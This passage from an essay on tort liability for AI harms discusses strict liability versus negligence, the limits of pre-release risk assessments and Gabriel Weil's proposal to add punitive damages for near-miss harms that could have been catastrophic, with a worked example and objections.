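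The company knows no more about an unlisted risk than anyone else does. Strict liability still gives it a reason to search for such risks, limit its release or buy insurance, because it will have to pay for any harm that results. Negligence gives it less reason, because it owes nothing for harm it could not reasonably have foreseen.

Rules made in advance are weakest against risks that nobody has named. A regulator can easily check that a provider has assessed twenty listed risks, so the provider may focus on documenting those instead of looking for others. Fry notes that in risk-based regulation, regulators also use risk categories to decide where to spend their time. A harm from a system in a low category may therefore get little attention. Kolt complained that early proposals, including the draft AI Act, had a gap for general-purpose systems, and Article 55 of the Act now fills part of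 it.

Written risk assessments may be more useful than their critics suggest, because after an accident a dated assessment is evidence of what the developer had foreseen. But this could make a company reluctant to write risks down, particularly in the United States, where evidence that it knew of a danger and ignored it can lead to higher damages. Objective tests like the one in the EU directive reduce this problem, since a company gains nothing by staying ignorant.

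Liability is weakest when the harm is very large. Suppose a start-up worth £50 million sells a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £10 billion of harm. The expected harm is £10 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than £50 million, so its own expected loss is only £50,000 a year. A safeguard that removes the danger for £1 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company far more than the £50,000 it could expect to save.

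Some catastrophes would be uninsurable, because no company or insurer could pay for them and there might be no court left to hear the case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts account for these risks in smaller cases, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that could have been much worse.

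In a simplified version, let *P* be the probability of the catastrophe, *H* its cost, and *q* the probability of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. The punitive damages would be

*P* × *H* / *q*.

If the catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and would cost £1 trillion, the expected loss is £10 million. If the smaller accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the damages are £1 billion, so before release the company would also expect to pay £10 million on average.

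This is attractive for unlisted risks because the court sets the damages after an accident has revealed how the system can fail. The developer doesn't need to have listed that failure. Weil also wants strict liability for especially dangerous AI systems, and compulsory insurance so that companies can pay more of what they owe.

The main objection is that courts cannot reliably estimate *P*. If a jury chose 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the damages would be £10 billion, and no record of past catastrophes could show which figure was right. American law is another obstacle. Courts there usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Legislators could change the rule on conduct more easily than the limit on the size of awards. And if no smaller accident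 happens before the catastrophe, there will be no earlier case in which a court could award damages for the risk.
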